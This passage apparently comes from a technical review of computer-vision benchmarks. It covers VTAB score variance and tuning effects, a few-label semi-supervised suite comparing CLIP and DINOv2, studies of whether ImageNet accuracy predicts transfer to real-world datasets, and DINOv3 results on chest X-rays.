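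Most of the remaining differences between methods come from the structured tasks. The gap between the best and worst of the thirteen methods is about 1.7 points on the natural group, 2.4 on the specialised group and 6 on the structured group. Scores on the structured tasks can also still improve a lot. Accuracy on SmallNORB azimuth is below 40% with 1,000 labels, but networks trained on the full training set reached almost 100% in 2019, so wrong labels can't explain the low scores.

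### Seeds, test sets and tuning

The limited size of the test sets adds little uncertainty to the 19-task mean. According to *FlexLoRA*, they range from 711 images for KITTI to 73,728 for each dSprites task. With these sizes and typical accuracies from Mai and colleagues, the mean has a standard error of about 0.12 points, so two methods must differ by about a third of a point for an unpaired test to separate them. KITTI's test set contributes over 40% of the mean's variance.

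Random seeds add less variation. *Promoting Ensemble Diversity with Interactive Bayesian Distributional Robustness for Fine-tuning Foundation Models* (Pham, Truong and colleagues, 2025) reports standard deviations of 0.11 to 0.44 points per task over three runs of its method, IBDR. If the tasks vary independently, the standard deviation of the mean across tasks is about 0.06 points. IBDR combines four fine-tuned models, so its scores probably vary less than a single model's would. *Revisit Visual Prompt Tuning* (2025) also averages three seeds, and *LOFT* averages five. But every run trains on the same 1,000 images per task, so these figures don't show how much the scores would change with a different 1,000.

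Scores depend heavily on tuning. Zhai and colleagues repeated part of their study with 100 random combinations of settings per task instead of four. The score of the network without pretraining rose from 42.1% to 59.2%, and that of the network pretrained with labels rose from 65.6% to 71.2%. Labels plus Exemplar overtook labels plus Rotation, 72.7% to 71.5%. On CLEVR count, labels plus Exemplar rose from 47.1% to 96.4%, so its apparent weakness at counting came largely from poor settings. Mai and colleagues found that the rate at which training randomly skips parts of the network was particularly important, and that setting it to zero made results significantly worse.

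A new method can therefore look better only because it was tuned more carefully than its rivals. *Adaptation Circuits for Compute-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) guards against this by rerunning each rival's official code with the settings that the rival's developers tuned for each task. *SaMA* takes all of its rivals' scores from an earlier paper, and *LOFT* takes some of its rivals' scores this way.

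Copying scores from other papers is risky because the protocol varies. *FlexLoRA* trains its final model on all 1,000 images, as the 2019 rules intended, while *LOFT* trains on 800. Papers also average the scores differently. *Aggregate, Decompose, and Fine-Tune* (2023) reports both averages, and the same linear probe scores 53.0% as a mean over tasks and 57.7% as a mean over groups. That 4.7-point difference is larger than the range of scores across the thirteen methods.

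The comparison of IBDR with LoRA shows how misleading reported averages can be. Pham and colleagues report averages of 73.6% for IBDR and 68.4% for LoRA, but the 19 scores in their table average 73.8% and 72.0%, which cuts IBDR's lead from more than five points to less than two. LoRA as tuned by Mai and colleagues averages 74.4% on the same tasks, slightly more than IBDR. Its advantage over IBDR comes entirely from CIFAR-100, where it scores 85.7%, compared with 67.1% for LoRA in the IBDR paper. Tuning may not be the only reason for that difference, because the linear probe, which has very little to tune, also scores 78.1% on CIFAR-100 in their study and 64.4% in *Aggregate, Decompose, and Fine-Tune*. The papers may also differ in how they prepare the images or in which version of the pretrained weights they use.

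## A six-dataset suite with a few labels per class

VTAB gives every task 1,000 labelled images. In *Revisiting Semi-Supervised Learning in the Era of Foundation Models*, Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) took six of its datasets and instead allowed between 1 and 80 labels per class. They built the suite to compare methods of semi-supervised learning, which trains models on a few labelled images and many unlabelled ones, in this case thousands. Their main comparison includes only two pretrained models, a CLIP network and a DINOv2 network of similar size, so the suite mostly ranks training methods.

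### Semi-supervised methods and their old test sets

Most semi-supervised methods rely on pseudo-labels, which are the model's own guesses about unlabelled images. If the model gives class $c$ the probability $p(c \mid x)$ for image $x$, the pseudo-label is

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_c \, p(c \mid x) \quad \text{if} \quad \max_c \, p(c \mid x) \ge \tau,$$

and training skips the image if no class reaches the threshold $\tau$. A high threshold keeps out most wrong guesses but leaves few images to learn from. With a low one, the model may end up learning its own mistakes.

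FixMatch takes a pseudo-label from a lightly altered copy of an image and trains the model to predict the same label for a heavily altered copy. It uses only pseudo-labels whose confidence is above a single fixed threshold. FlexMatch sets a separate threshold for each class, and SoftMatch gives uncertain pseudo-labels less weight instead of discarding them. All three were designed for networks with random starting weights. *Erasing the Bias* (Gan and Wei, 2024) introduced FineSSL, which starts from a pretrained model such as CLIP and tries to correct its bias towards some classes.

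Zhang and colleagues object that researchers kept testing such methods on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, STL-10 (another ten-class set of small photographs) and Food-101 after pretrained models had made these datasets easy. *Language-Assisted Debiasing and Smoothing for Foundation Model-Based Semi-Supervised Learning* (2025), for example, uses all four and one set of bird photographs.

The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of linear probes trained on limited labels. The first three datasets are older, widely used benchmarks, and the other six make up the new suite.

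| Dataset | CLIP | DINOv2 | DINOv2's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 85.0 | 91.7 | 6.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 78.3 | 88.1 | 9.8 |
| Food-101 | 80.2 | 83.1 | 2.9 |
| DTD | 61.8 | 66.7 | 4.9 |
| SUN397 | 63.7 | 65.3 | 1.6 |
| Resisc45 | 69.3 | 52.4 | −16.9 |
| Retinopathy | 35.9 | 41.2 | 5.3 |
| CLEVR count | 33.1 | 30.5 | −2.6 |
| KITTI | 51.1 | 51.3 | 0.2 |

Both models score at least 78% on the old datasets and below 70% on every new one. Part of that difference comes from having fewer labels. The CIFAR-100 probes had 100 labels per class and the DTD and SUN397 probes had six, so the scores don't show how much harder the new images are in themselves.

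CIFAR-10 also looks less saturated with a few labels per class than with its full training set, where the leading frozen models nearly tie. DINOv2 leads CLIP by 6.7 points, or about 670 test images, which gives a z-score of about 15 in an unpaired test. Among the six replacement datasets, only Resisc45 separates the two models more. The team picked datasets for low accuracy, which doesn't guarantee that they separate models well.

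Both networks here are much smaller than today's leading models, so a version of CIFAR-10 with few labels might not separate those models. TURTLE's near-perfect result without labels suggests that it would not, but TURTLE learns from thousands of unlabelled images. A probe learns only from the few labelled images, which is a harder task, so the leading models' scores might still differ.

### The six datasets

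| Dataset | Task | Classes | Labels per class | Labelled images | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DTD | Recognise textures | 47 | 3 or 6 | 141 or 282 | 1,880 |
| SUN397 | Recognise scenes | 397 | 3 or 6 | 1,191 or 2,382 | 21,750 |
| Resisc45 | Recognise landscapes from above | 45 | 1 or 2 | 45 or 90 | 6,300 |
| Retinopathy | Grade eye disease | 5 | 40 or 80 | 200 or 400 | 42,670 |
| CLEVR count | Count objects in synthetic scenes | 8 | 10 or 20 | 80 or 160 | 15,000 |
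| KITTI | Judge the distance to a vehicle | 4 | 5 or 10 | 20 or 40 | 711 |

(The paper's own summary of the suite lists 4 or 8 labels per class for Retinopathy and 1 or 2 for CLEVR, but its results tables use the figures given here.)

Each dataset comes from a different domain. Four of the six tasks are recognition, one is counting, and one is judging distance. The training pools, including unlabelled images, range from 3,008 images for DTD to 56,000 for CLEVR. Zhang and colleagues chose label counts low enough for frozen models to struggle. Each dataset has two label budgets, making 12 settings in total, and the summary score is the unweighted mean of the 12 accuracies.

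The low scores on Retinopathy can be explained by a difference in class balance between the training and test images. In VTAB, a model can probably reach 73.6% on this task by giving every scan the most common label. The new suite appears to use the same test scans, yet no method in its main results exceeds 56.0%. Its labelled images are balanced across the five grades of disease, while most test scans show healthy eyes. A model trained on the balanced images is unlikely to learn to favour the healthy class, so its accuracy depends partly on how often it predicts "healthy". Averaging the accuracy of the five classes would better measure how well a model recognises the disease.

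### Tuning without validation labels

With one label per class, researchers have no labelled images to hold back for choosing settings such as the learning rate. Some have tuned on a large labelled validation set or even on the test set. This gives a method far more labels than the few-label setting allows, so its score is weak evidence of how well it would work for someone who has only a few.

Zhang and colleagues hold back only unlabelled images, from 752 for DTD to 17,401 for SUN397. They score each candidate setting on these images with seven criteria that need no labels. Four criteria (adjusted mutual information, the adjusted Rand index, V-measure and the Fowlkes-Mallows index) measure how well the model's predictions agree with clusters of similar images. A fifth, based on the nuclear norm of the predictions, favours answers that are confident but spread over many classes. RankMe estimates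 how many independent directions the features use. The last is the Calinski-Harabasz index,

$$CH = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k} n_i \lVert c_i - c \rVert^2 / (k-1)}{\sum_{i=1}^{k} \sum_{x \in C_i} \lVert x - c_i \rVert^2 / (n-k)},$$

for $n$ images in $k$ clusters, where cluster $C_i$ has $n_i$ images and centre $c_i$, and $c$ is the centre of all the images. It is high when the clusters are compact and far apart.

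Each criterion ranks all the settings. If $r_{ij}$ is the rank of setting $i$ on criterion $j$, the team picks the setting with the lowest average rank,

$$A_i = \frac{1}{7} \sum_{j=1}^{7} r_{ij}.$$

Ranks make it possible to combine criteria with quite different scales.

The paper also lists each method's score with random hyperparameters, with the hyperparameters that RankMe alone would pick, and with the best ones in the method's range. The table gives average scores, in per cent, over the suite's 12 settings for four methods that fine-tune CLIP with LoRA. All averages except those in the seven-criteria column are calculated from the published scores.

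| Method | Random | RankMe alone | Seven criteria | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 37.1 | 52.3 | 55.7 | 60.1 |
| FixMatch | 50.9 | 48.8 | 53.7 | 56.6 |
| SoftMatch | 53.8 | 51.7 | 59.7 | 61.3 |
| FineSSL | 46.6 | 47.4 | 53.9 | 54.7 |

The seven criteria together do better than RankMe alone for all four methods, but the shortfall from the best possible score varies by method. It is 4.4 points for fine-tuning on labels alone and 1.6 for SoftMatch. As a result, SoftMatch's lead over fine-tuning on labels alone grows from 1.2 points with ideal settings to 4.0 under the suite's protocol, while under RankMe alone SoftMatch is slightly behind.

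Fine-tuning on labels alone falls furthest behind on Retinopathy with 80 labels per class, where it scores 42.2% versus 58.2%, and on KITTI with 10 labels per class, where it scores 64.3% versus 77.9%.

The methods also had different search ranges. According to the paper's appendix, label-only fine-tuning with LoRA had 24 combinations of settings: two LoRA matrix sizes, two strengths of image distortion, two rates of randomly skipping parts of the network, and three learning rates. The semi-supervised methods had only the three learning rates. Their skipping rate stayed at zero, which Mai and colleagues, several of whom also worked on this paper, had found to make fine-tuning significantly worse. This may have held the semi-supervised methods back, and it makes the comparison less fair than the careful choice of criteria suggests.

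*Systematic Comparison of Semi supervised and Self supervised Learning for Medical Image* (2024) instead counts the validation images used for tuning as part of the label budget. It is aimed at medical problems with 30 to 1,000 labelled images per class. That approach would work for Retinopathy's 80 labels per class but not for Resisc45's one or two.

### Fine-tuning on labels alone

The study's main finding is that unlabelled images often don't help. The table shows the average accuracy, in per cent, over all 12 settings. AdaptFormer, like LoRA, is a parameter-efficient fine-tuning method. It adds small trainable layers to the network.

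| Method | CLIP, LoRA | CLIP, AdaptFormer | DINOv2, LoRA | DINOv2, AdaptFormer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 55.7 | 55.6 | 56.0 | 51.6 |
| FixMatch | 53.7 | 53.7 | 47.6 | 47.7 |
| FlexMatch | 56.2 | 53.9 | 48.6 | 47.8 |
| SoftMatch | 59.7 | 56.3 | 50.2 | 48.5 |
| FineSSL | 53.9 | 51.6 | 49.8 | 46.8 |
| V-PET | 60.5 | 61.0 | 61.2 | 61.5 |

Excluding V-PET, the team's own method, the paper compares training on labels alone with a semi-supervised method in 16 cases. Training on labels alone does better in 13, and the three exceptions all use CLIP. The paper's abstract says that labels alone often surpass the traditional methods, while its discussion calls the two approaches comparable.

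Every method does worse on average when training updates all of the network's weights. Training on the labels alone then averages 47.4% with CLIP and 43.5% with DINOv2, still ahead of all four semi-supervised methods. The researchers suspect that noisy pseudo-labels damage what the network learned in pretraining. They note that a study from seven years earlier made similar observations about semi-supervised learning.

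For DINOv2, however, the finding depends heavily on KITTI. With LoRA, labels alone beat SoftMatch by 5.8 points over all 12 settings, but by only 0.7 without the two KITTI settings. With AdaptFormer, they lead by 3.1 points overall but trail by 0.9 without KITTI. KITTI has 20 or 40 labelled images, depending on the setting, and 711 test images. With 20 labels, FixMatch with DINOv2 and LoRA scored 14.8%, well below the 25% or so expected from random guessing among four classes. Training evidently went wrong, and a failure on one small dataset is weak evidence about whether unlabelled images help in general.

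Unlabelled images help a great deal on Resisc45, a dataset of aerial photographs. With two labels per class, FineSSL with DINOv2 and LoRA reaches 87.4%, compared with 63.1% for labels alone, so it is worth trying on aerial photographs despite its poor average. On Retinopathy with 80 labels per class, it scores 24.6%, compared with 48.0% for labels alone. FineSSL's corrections for class bias may hurt when class sizes are this unequal.

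V-PET starts from the observation that different models make different mistakes. It works as follows. First, the team fine-tunes CLIP and DINOv2 on the labelled images, each with LoRA and with AdaptFormer, which makes four models. Each model then votes for one class on every unlabelled image, and the pseudo-label is the average of the votes,

$$\bar{p}(x) = \frac{1}{4} \sum_{m=1}^{4} \text{onehot}\big(\arg\max_c \, p_m(c \mid x)\big),$$

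where "onehot" stands for a list with a 1 for the chosen class and 0 for the others. If three models vote for "forest" and one for "meadow", the label is 75% forest and 25% meadow. Finally, the team goes back to the original pretrained weights and fine-tunes one model on these labels. There is no confidence threshold to choose. Counting votes also stops the most confident model from dominating, which can happen when averaging probabilities, because the four models express confidence on different scales.

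V-PET has the highest average in all four columns, but it uses two backbones while its rivals use one. A version that combines LoRA and AdaptFormer on a single backbone averages 59.3% and 59.7% with CLIP, and 56.7% and 58.0% with DINOv2. The second backbone thus adds about one point for CLIP and about four for DINOv2. V-PET also needs five rounds of fine-tuning where the others need one.

V-PET's lead over SoftMatch with CLIP and LoRA is only 0.8 points, which could be due to chance. With test sets of these sizes, two averages over 12 settings must differ by roughly one point before an unpaired test can distinguish them. In the other columns, V-PET leads the four older methods by at least 4.7 points, which is too much to attribute to the choice of test images.

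### More labels or fewer

The next table shows whether smaller label budgets spread the scores out. It gives the gap in points between the best and worst of five methods (labels only, FixMatch, FlexMatch, SoftMatch and FineSSL), all with CLIP and LoRA.

| Dataset | Smaller budget | Larger budget |
|---|---|---|
| DTD | 7 | 5 |
| SUN397 | 10 | 11 |
| Resisc45 | 31 | 12 |
| Retinopathy | 10 | 13 |
| CLEVR count | 7 | 37 |
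| KITTI | 17 | 16 |

On Resisc45, the smaller label budget separates the methods better, as expected. Accuracy ranges from 47.6% to 78.7% with one label per class, and the weaker methods largely catch up with two. On CLEVR, the larger budget separates them better. Every method scores between 30% and 37% with ten labels per class, which looks like the beginning of a floor effect, while the range with 20 is 38.1% to 75.4%. The best budget for separating methods therefore depends on the dataset, and one that is too small can hide differences just as a full training set does on CIFAR-10.

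Some of the spread on CLEVR may not be reproducible, though. FlexMatch's score drops from 75.4% to 52.2% when AdaptFormer replaces LoRA, while the score from training on labels alone hardly changes.

LabelBench, a benchmark for active learning, also varies the label budget but keeps CIFAR-10 as one of its datasets. In active learning, an algorithm chooses which images people should label next. One set of LabelBench experiments compares random choice with five other strategies, using a CLIP network retrained with FlexMatch as the budget grows. The ImageNet budgets run to about 400,000 labels, or some 400 per class, far more than any budget in the six-dataset suite. CIFAR-10 can still be useful for comparing these strategies if some reach a given accuracy with fewer labels. The comparison doesn't help in choosing between pretrained models, because every strategy uses the same one.

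### CLIP against DINOv2

The suite shows that neither of its two backbones is better on every dataset. With linear probes, CLIP leads by 16.9 points on Resisc45, and DINOv2 leads by 5.3 on Retinopathy. On KITTI they differ by 0.2 points, which is one or two test images. CLIP has the higher mean over the six datasets, 52.5% against 51.2%, but without Resisc45, DINOv2 would lead 51.0% to 49.1%.

After fine-tuning, the ranking of backbones depends on the method as well as the dataset. On CLEVR with 20 labels per class and no unlabelled images, DINOv2 beats CLIP with LoRA (61.7% to 50.8%) but loses with AdaptFormer (41.8% to 48.6%). The ranking reverses in the same way on KITTI with ten labels per class. These scores therefore reflect the backbone and the fine-tuning method together.

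Hyperparameter selection can also reverse the models' ranking. On KITTI, DINOv2 with LoRA scores 71.7% with hyperparameters selected using the seven criteria and 56.4% with those selected using RankMe, while CLIP scores 64.3% with either. Over all 12 settings, DINOv2 leads CLIP by 0.3 points under the suite's protocol, but CLIP would lead by about 1.8 points with the best possible hyperparameters.

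V-PET nearly removes the accuracy gap between the CLIP and DINOv2 backbones. With one label per class on Resisc45, LoRA trained only on the labels reaches 59.5% with CLIP and 48.6% with DINOv2. With V-PET, the two backbones reach 66.6% and 66.0%, presumably because both learn from the same pseudo-labels. This helps anyone limited to the weaker backbone, but a suite that used V-PET as its standard method could hardly rank backbones.

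The choice of labelled images adds further uncertainty. Resisc45's smaller budget includes only one labelled photograph of an airport, and an unusual one could hurt any method's accuracy. Zhang and colleagues' main results give one score per setting, without error bars, so readers can't tell how much the scores would change with different labelled images.

The published scores contain some signs of noise. Doubling the number of labels should normally raise accuracy, but accuracy fell in eight of the 120 comparisons across the six datasets, five methods, two backbones and two forms of parameter-efficient fine-tuning. Four of the drops were on Retinopathy and four on KITTI, where FixMatch with CLIP and LoRA lost 7.2 points when its labels doubled from 20 to 40. Unlucky labels or a poor choice of settings could cause such drops. Large test sets don't prevent either problem, as the drops on Retinopathy,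 which has the largest test set of the six, illustrate.

*Triple Expert Learning from Noisy Labels for Semi-Supervised Vision Foundation Model Adaptation* (2026) cites the study. Researchers who reuse the suite could fix much of this with little effort by drawing, say, ten sets of labelled images for each setting, giving every method the same ten sets, and reporting the average difference with its standard error. Sharing the sets would cancel some of the variation caused by which images are labelled, much as a paired test does for test images. LabelBench already averages its curves over repeated trials and adds confidence intervals, but these are rough because it runs only four trials on CIFAR-10 and two on ImageNet.

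## Six datasets from real applications

The few-label suite makes familiar images harder to classify by cutting the number of labels. In 2023, another team instead used images from datasets collected for practical purposes, such as monitoring wildlife or screening for eye disease. The team was responding to the older study that the set of twelve small datasets comes from.

### Better ImageNet networks on twelve small datasets

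Kornblith, Shlens and Le (2018), in *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, tested whether networks that are more accurate on ImageNet are also more accurate on twelve other datasets. They trained 16 convolutional networks on ImageNet, where accuracy ranged from 71.6% to 80.8%. They then evaluated each network on the other datasets twice, once with its weights frozen and a linear classifier on top, and once with all its weights fine-tuned.

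To combine easy and hard datasets, they converted each accuracy $p$ to log odds:

$$\operatorname{logit}(p) = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

On this scale, a rise from 99% to 99.5% counts about as much as a rise from 90% to 95%, because both halve the number of mistakes.

The correlation between ImageNet accuracy and average accuracy on the twelve datasets was 0.99 for frozen networks and 0.96 for fine-tuned ones. On CIFAR-10, frozen networks scored between 88.2% and 93.8%, a range of about 560 test images, and fine-tuned ones scored between 95.7% and 98.0%. CIFAR-10 could still separate these networks, but their ranking was mostly the same as on ImageNet. The Spearman rank correlation between fine-tuned CIFAR-10 accuracy and ImageNet accuracy, calculated from the published scores, is about 0.94.

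The near-perfect correlation for frozen networks held only when the team trained all of them with the same recipe. For publicly available checkpoints, it fell to 0.37, which is not statistically significant. Kornblith and colleagues traced the difference to four training choices, including label smoothing, which trains a network to be slightly less than certain of the right answer. These choices changed ImageNet accuracy by less than a point, but changed average accuracy on the twelve datasets by about as much as replacing the best network with the worst. People choosing a frozen backbone by its ImageNet score could therefore have chosen badly even for ordinary web photographs. The training choices mattered much less after fine-tuning.

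### Images from outside the web

Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023), in *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, point out that all twelve datasets came from the web, often through keyword searches on Flickr or Google. ImageNet also came from the web, so progress on it might carry over to these datasets but not to microscope or satellite images.

The six datasets were chosen using three criteria: the images had to come from varied sources and not from web scraping, domain experts had to have designed the task for a specific application, and well-tuned results had to be available for comparison. Four of the six come from competitions on the website Kaggle, where teams try to build the most accurate model.

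| Dataset | Task | Classes | Training images | Evaluation images | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech Camera Traps | Identify animals | 15 | 14,071 | 15,215 | Accuracy |
| APTOS 2019 | Grade diabetic eye disease | 5 | 2,930 | 732 | Weighted kappa |
| Human Protein Atlas | Locate proteins in cells | 28 | 22,582 | 5,664 | Macro F1 |
| SIIM-ISIC Melanoma | Detect skin cancer | 2 | 46,372 | 11,592 | AUROC |
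| Cassava Leaf Disease | Diagnose plant disease | 5 | 17,118 | 4,279 | Accuracy |
| EuroSAT | Classify land use from satellite images | 10 | 21,600 | 5,400 | Accuracy |

Three of the measures suit their tasks better than accuracy does. Quadratic weighted kappa penalises a wrong grade by the square of its distance from the right one:

$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2 O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2 E_{ij}}$$

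Here $O_{ij}$ is the number of images with true grade $i$ and predicted grade $j$, and $E_{ij}$ is the number expected by chance. Macro F1 combines missed cases and false alarms into a score for each class, then averages the scores, so rare proteins count as much as common ones. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random cancer image gets a higher score than a random harmless one. A model that never predicted cancer would reach 91.2% accuracy on the melanoma data, where 8.8% of images are positive, but its AUROC would be only 0.5.

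### Nineteen networks

The study compares 19 network architectures, from AlexNet (2012) to ConvNeXt (2022), with ImageNet accuracies from 57% to 83%. Each was pretrained on ImageNet and then fully fine-tuned on the new task. For each network and dataset, the team tried all 60 combinations of three training schedules, four learning rates and five strengths of weight decay, and reported the best result. On the Kaggle datasets, they seem to have picked the best result using the same images they report scores for, which would make those scores slightly too high.

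Across all 19 networks, higher ImageNet accuracy was associated with better results on the new tasks. The weakest networks account for much of this trend, so the team also fitted lines to the 14 networks above 70%. The table gives the results of those fits, with every measure on a scale from 0 to 100. The slope is the points gained on the new task per point gained on ImageNet.

| Dataset | Range of the 14 scores | Correlation with ImageNet | Slope |
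|---|---|---|---|
| Camera traps | 68.8–78.5 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Eye disease | 91.3–93.0 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Proteins | 57.8–70.2 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| Melanoma | 94.6–96.3 | 0.44 | 0.05 |
| Cassava | 86.3–89.0 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| EuroSAT | 98.7–99.3 | 0.05 | 0.00 |

A network ten points better on ImageNet would be expected to gain about 2.9 points on the protein images, 1.1 on the camera traps and at most half a point on the other four datasets. The best network on cassava leaves was VGG-13, a 2014 design with the lowest ImageNet accuracy of the 14 networks (71.6%).

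The team considered whether the datasets' size or number of classes had produced this result. Their datasets have between 2 and 28 classes, a range that includes CIFAR-10's ten. When they fine-tuned models on CIFAR-10 using their own procedure, accuracy again correlated strongly with ImageNet accuracy, so the fine-tuning method doesn't explain the flat slopes.

### Telling a ceiling from a failure to transfer

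A flat slope can have two causes. The new task may be so easy that even mediocre networks are close to the highest attainable score. Or there may be plenty of room for improvement, but the changes that help on ImageNet don't help on this task.

Fang and colleagues illustrate the first case with MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits. A network with mediocre ImageNet accuracy already scores 99% on MNIST, so a better network can't gain much. A flat slope therefore doesn't show whether the better network's improvements would be useful for reading digits.

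To tell the two cases apart, they look for a system that does clearly better on the same task. If one exists, the networks were not at the ceiling. They wanted well-tuned baselines for this comparison. Kaggle competitors have strong incentives to find every improvement they can, so the leaderboards show what performance is possible.

On the eye disease dataset, for example, the 14 networks are within 1.7 points of each other, but better training still raised scores, so they had not reached a ceiling. On Kaggle's hidden test set, larger images, more varied distortions of the training images and extra training data raised kappa by at least 0.03. With these changes, ResNet-50 scored 0.896 and the deeper ResNet-152 scored 0.890, so the added depth did not help. The winning team's version of Inception-ResNet v2 scored 0.927 on its own, compared with 0.896 for the researchers' version.

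On cassava leaves, the winning Kaggle team combined several networks and reached 91.3%. Individually, its EfficientNet B4, MobileNet and Vision Transformer scored 89.5%, 89.4% and 88.8%. There was room for improvement, but switching between these three networks would hardly have helped.

Failing to find a better system doesn't prove that a dataset has no headroom, as finding one would prove that it does, because nobody may have found the right method yet. Kaggle winners also often combine many networks and use outside data. Their scores show that the task allows better results, but a single network trained on the original data might not match them.

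The evidence that accuracy on camera traps can still improve comes from a stronger model, because that dataset was not one of the four Kaggle competitions. The largest CLIP network in the study scored 83.2% on it after fine-tuning, compared with 78.5% for the best of the 19 ImageNet networks. The CLIP network also beat all 19 on the other five datasets, by between 0.2 points (EuroSAT) and 1.1 points (proteins and melanoma).

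### EuroSAT is saturated

EuroSAT is more like MNIST than the eye disease dataset. Its best and fifth-best networks score 99.28% and 99.17%, a difference of about six images. An unpaired test gives a z-score of 0.65, so chance could easily explain the gap. Even the best and worst of the 14 networks differ by only 31 images. That difference has a z-score of about 3.0, which would not be significant after a Bonferroni correction for the 91 possible pairs.

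EuroSAT's saturation index under Akhtar and colleagues' formulas is 0.99 at the default setting and 0.65 with the full test size. The corresponding values for CIFAR-10, calculated from the nine frozen models, were 0.99 and 0.33, so EuroSAT is no better at separating the leading networks in this study than CIFAR-10 is at separating frozen ones. The largest CLIP network reaches 99.48% accuracy and classifies about 11 more images correctly than the best ImageNet network, but this lead isn't significant in an unpaired test either.

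EuroSAT therefore meets both conditions for saturation, at least for networks fine-tuned on thousands of labelled, ordinary colour images. Fang and colleagues describe it as an extreme case, close to saturation. Simumba, Lehmann and colleagues (2025) left it out of *GEO-Bench-2*, their suite of satellite and aerial datasets, because most well-trained models exceed 98% on it. A dataset can therefore fail to separate strong models even when its images come from a real application.

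### How far the slopes can be trusted

With only 14 networks, a correlation has to exceed about 0.53 to be significant at the 5% level, and none of the six does. The two steeper slopes also depend on a single network, DeiT-tiny, a small Vision Transformer that does badly on several of the tasks. Refitting the lines from the published scores without it lowers the protein slope from 0.29 to 0.01 and the camera trap slope to about −0.04. This strengthens the case that ImageNet accuracy is a poor guide above 70%, but it weakens the claim that newer architectures help on these two datasets.

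A flat slope is also not evidence that the new datasets rank networks well, because random scores would produce one too. A replacement benchmark needs datasets that separate models and rank them reproducibly.

Camera traps does well on the first point, since its scores span almost ten points over 15,215 images, far more than chance would produce. There is also some evidence on the second point. Across the 14 networks, camera traps and eye disease have a rank correlation of 0.94 (Spearman's rho, calculated from the published scores), although one dataset contains animal photographs and the other retina scans. ImageNet's correlation with camera traps is −0.02. The correlation between camera traps and the other datasets is lower for cassava (0.67), melanoma (0.46) and proteins (0.41), and close to zero for EuroSAT (−0.02).

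The agreement in results across such different images is striking, but it might come from the fine-tuning procedure. Some networks may be easier to fine-tune with this team's settings and therefore do well on both datasets. To rule this out, a second team would have to repeat the experiment with a different procedure.

In a related test on all 19 networks, Fang and colleagues found that for every dataset except EuroSAT, ImageNet accuracy combined with the average score on the other datasets predicted performance better than ImageNet accuracy alone. They suggest using the average of the six tasks as a benchmark. But proteins and camera traps account for about three-quarters of the total spread among the 14 networks, so they would largely determine the ranking in a plain average, and EuroSAT would have almost no effect on it.

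Web origin may not be the reason for the flat slopes. The team measured how much each dataset's images differ from ImageNet's using the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the statistics of a network's features on two sets of images. The six new datasets average about 185 and the twelve web datasets about 104. But FGVC-Aircraft, a web dataset, has a distance of 183, which is higher than the distances of three of the new datasets. In the 2018 study, the fine-tuned ranking on FGVC-Aircraft (rho of about 0.59) also followed the ImageNet ranking less closely than the CIFAR-10 ranking did. But Proteins has the steepest published slope despite being the furthest from ImageNet of all 18 datasets, so neither a dataset's source nor its distance from ImageNet fully accounts for the pattern.

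The study is also of little use for choosing among current frozen models. It compares architectures with ImageNet pretraining, and even the CLIP networks it includes are from 2021 and were fine-tuned. Pretraining data can matter more than architecture. On camera traps, ViT-B/16 scored 72.1% with ImageNet pretraining and 77.8% with CLIP pretraining, while on eye disease the CLIP version was half a point worse. The team conjectures that a large enough model trained on enough web data will do well on most web datasets, but that this may not work for other images. The 2025 models' high scores on the small web datasets are consistent with the conjecture about web images. Testing the conjecture about other images requires evaluating newer models on images from outside the web.

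### DINOv3 on chest X-rays

Tayebi Arasteh, Shaigan and colleagues (2025) ran such a test in *Resolution scaling governs DINOv3 transfer performance in chest radiograph classification*, using 816,183 X-rays from seven datasets, six of adults and one of children. They compared two mid-sized networks, ViT-B/16 and ConvNeXt-B, each pretrained either with supervision on ImageNet-21K or with DINOv3. They also tested ViT-B/16 with DINOv2 pretraining. They fine-tuned all the weights and measured the average AUROC across the diagnoses in each dataset.

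The ranking depended on image size. At 224 pixels, the ViT-B/16 pretrained with DINOv3 beat the one pretrained with DINOv2 on only one of the six adult datasets. At 512 pixels, it won on all six, by 0.4 to 1.3 points. Most of the gains from higher resolution were on small or sharply bounded abnormalities, which shrinking an X-ray can blur.

The team also trained a small two-layer classifier on features from a frozen DINOv3 with seven billion weights. The table compares this model with the fine-tuned ConvNeXt-B, which has about 89 million weights, on six of the datasets. All images are 512 pixels wide, and AUROC is on a scale from 0 to 100.

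| Dataset | Fine-tuned, ImageNet pretraining | Fine-tuned, DINOv3 pretraining | Frozen 7B DINOv3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedi-CXR (children) | 74.0 | 73.6 | 69.4 |
| VinDr-CXR | 89.7 | 90.5 | 86.8 |
| ChestX-ray14 | 81.5 | 82.3 | 77.7 |
| CheXpert | 81.6 | 82.5 | 78.9 |
| MIMIC-CXR | 82.2 | 82.7 | 78.9 |
| UKA-CXR | 88.4 | 88.5 | 85.4 |

The frozen model is roughly 80 times as large as the fine-tuned DINOv3 network but scores about 3 to 5 points lower in every row, so adapting the weights helps more on these tasks than using a huge frozen backbone. LoRA did better than full fine-tuning with VTAB's 1,000 labels, but here it did 1.3 to 5.1 points worse on three datasets with 78,000 to 153,000 training images.

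DINOv3-7B was the only frozen model in the study, so these results don't rank frozen backbones. PE-core or a model pretrained on medical images might do better or worse. The results also can't separate the effect of freezing from that of size, because the team didn't freeze the smaller networks or fine-tune the large one. *Does DINOv3 Set a New Medical Vision Standard?* (2025) compared model sizes and found that larger DINOv3 models and higher resolutions didn't reliably improve results on medical images.

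On the children's dataset, all five combinations of network and pretraining scored between 73.6 and 74.1 at 512 pixels. This looks like stagnation, but the test could also have missed real differences, because with only 1,397 test images each score has a margin of error of more than two points.

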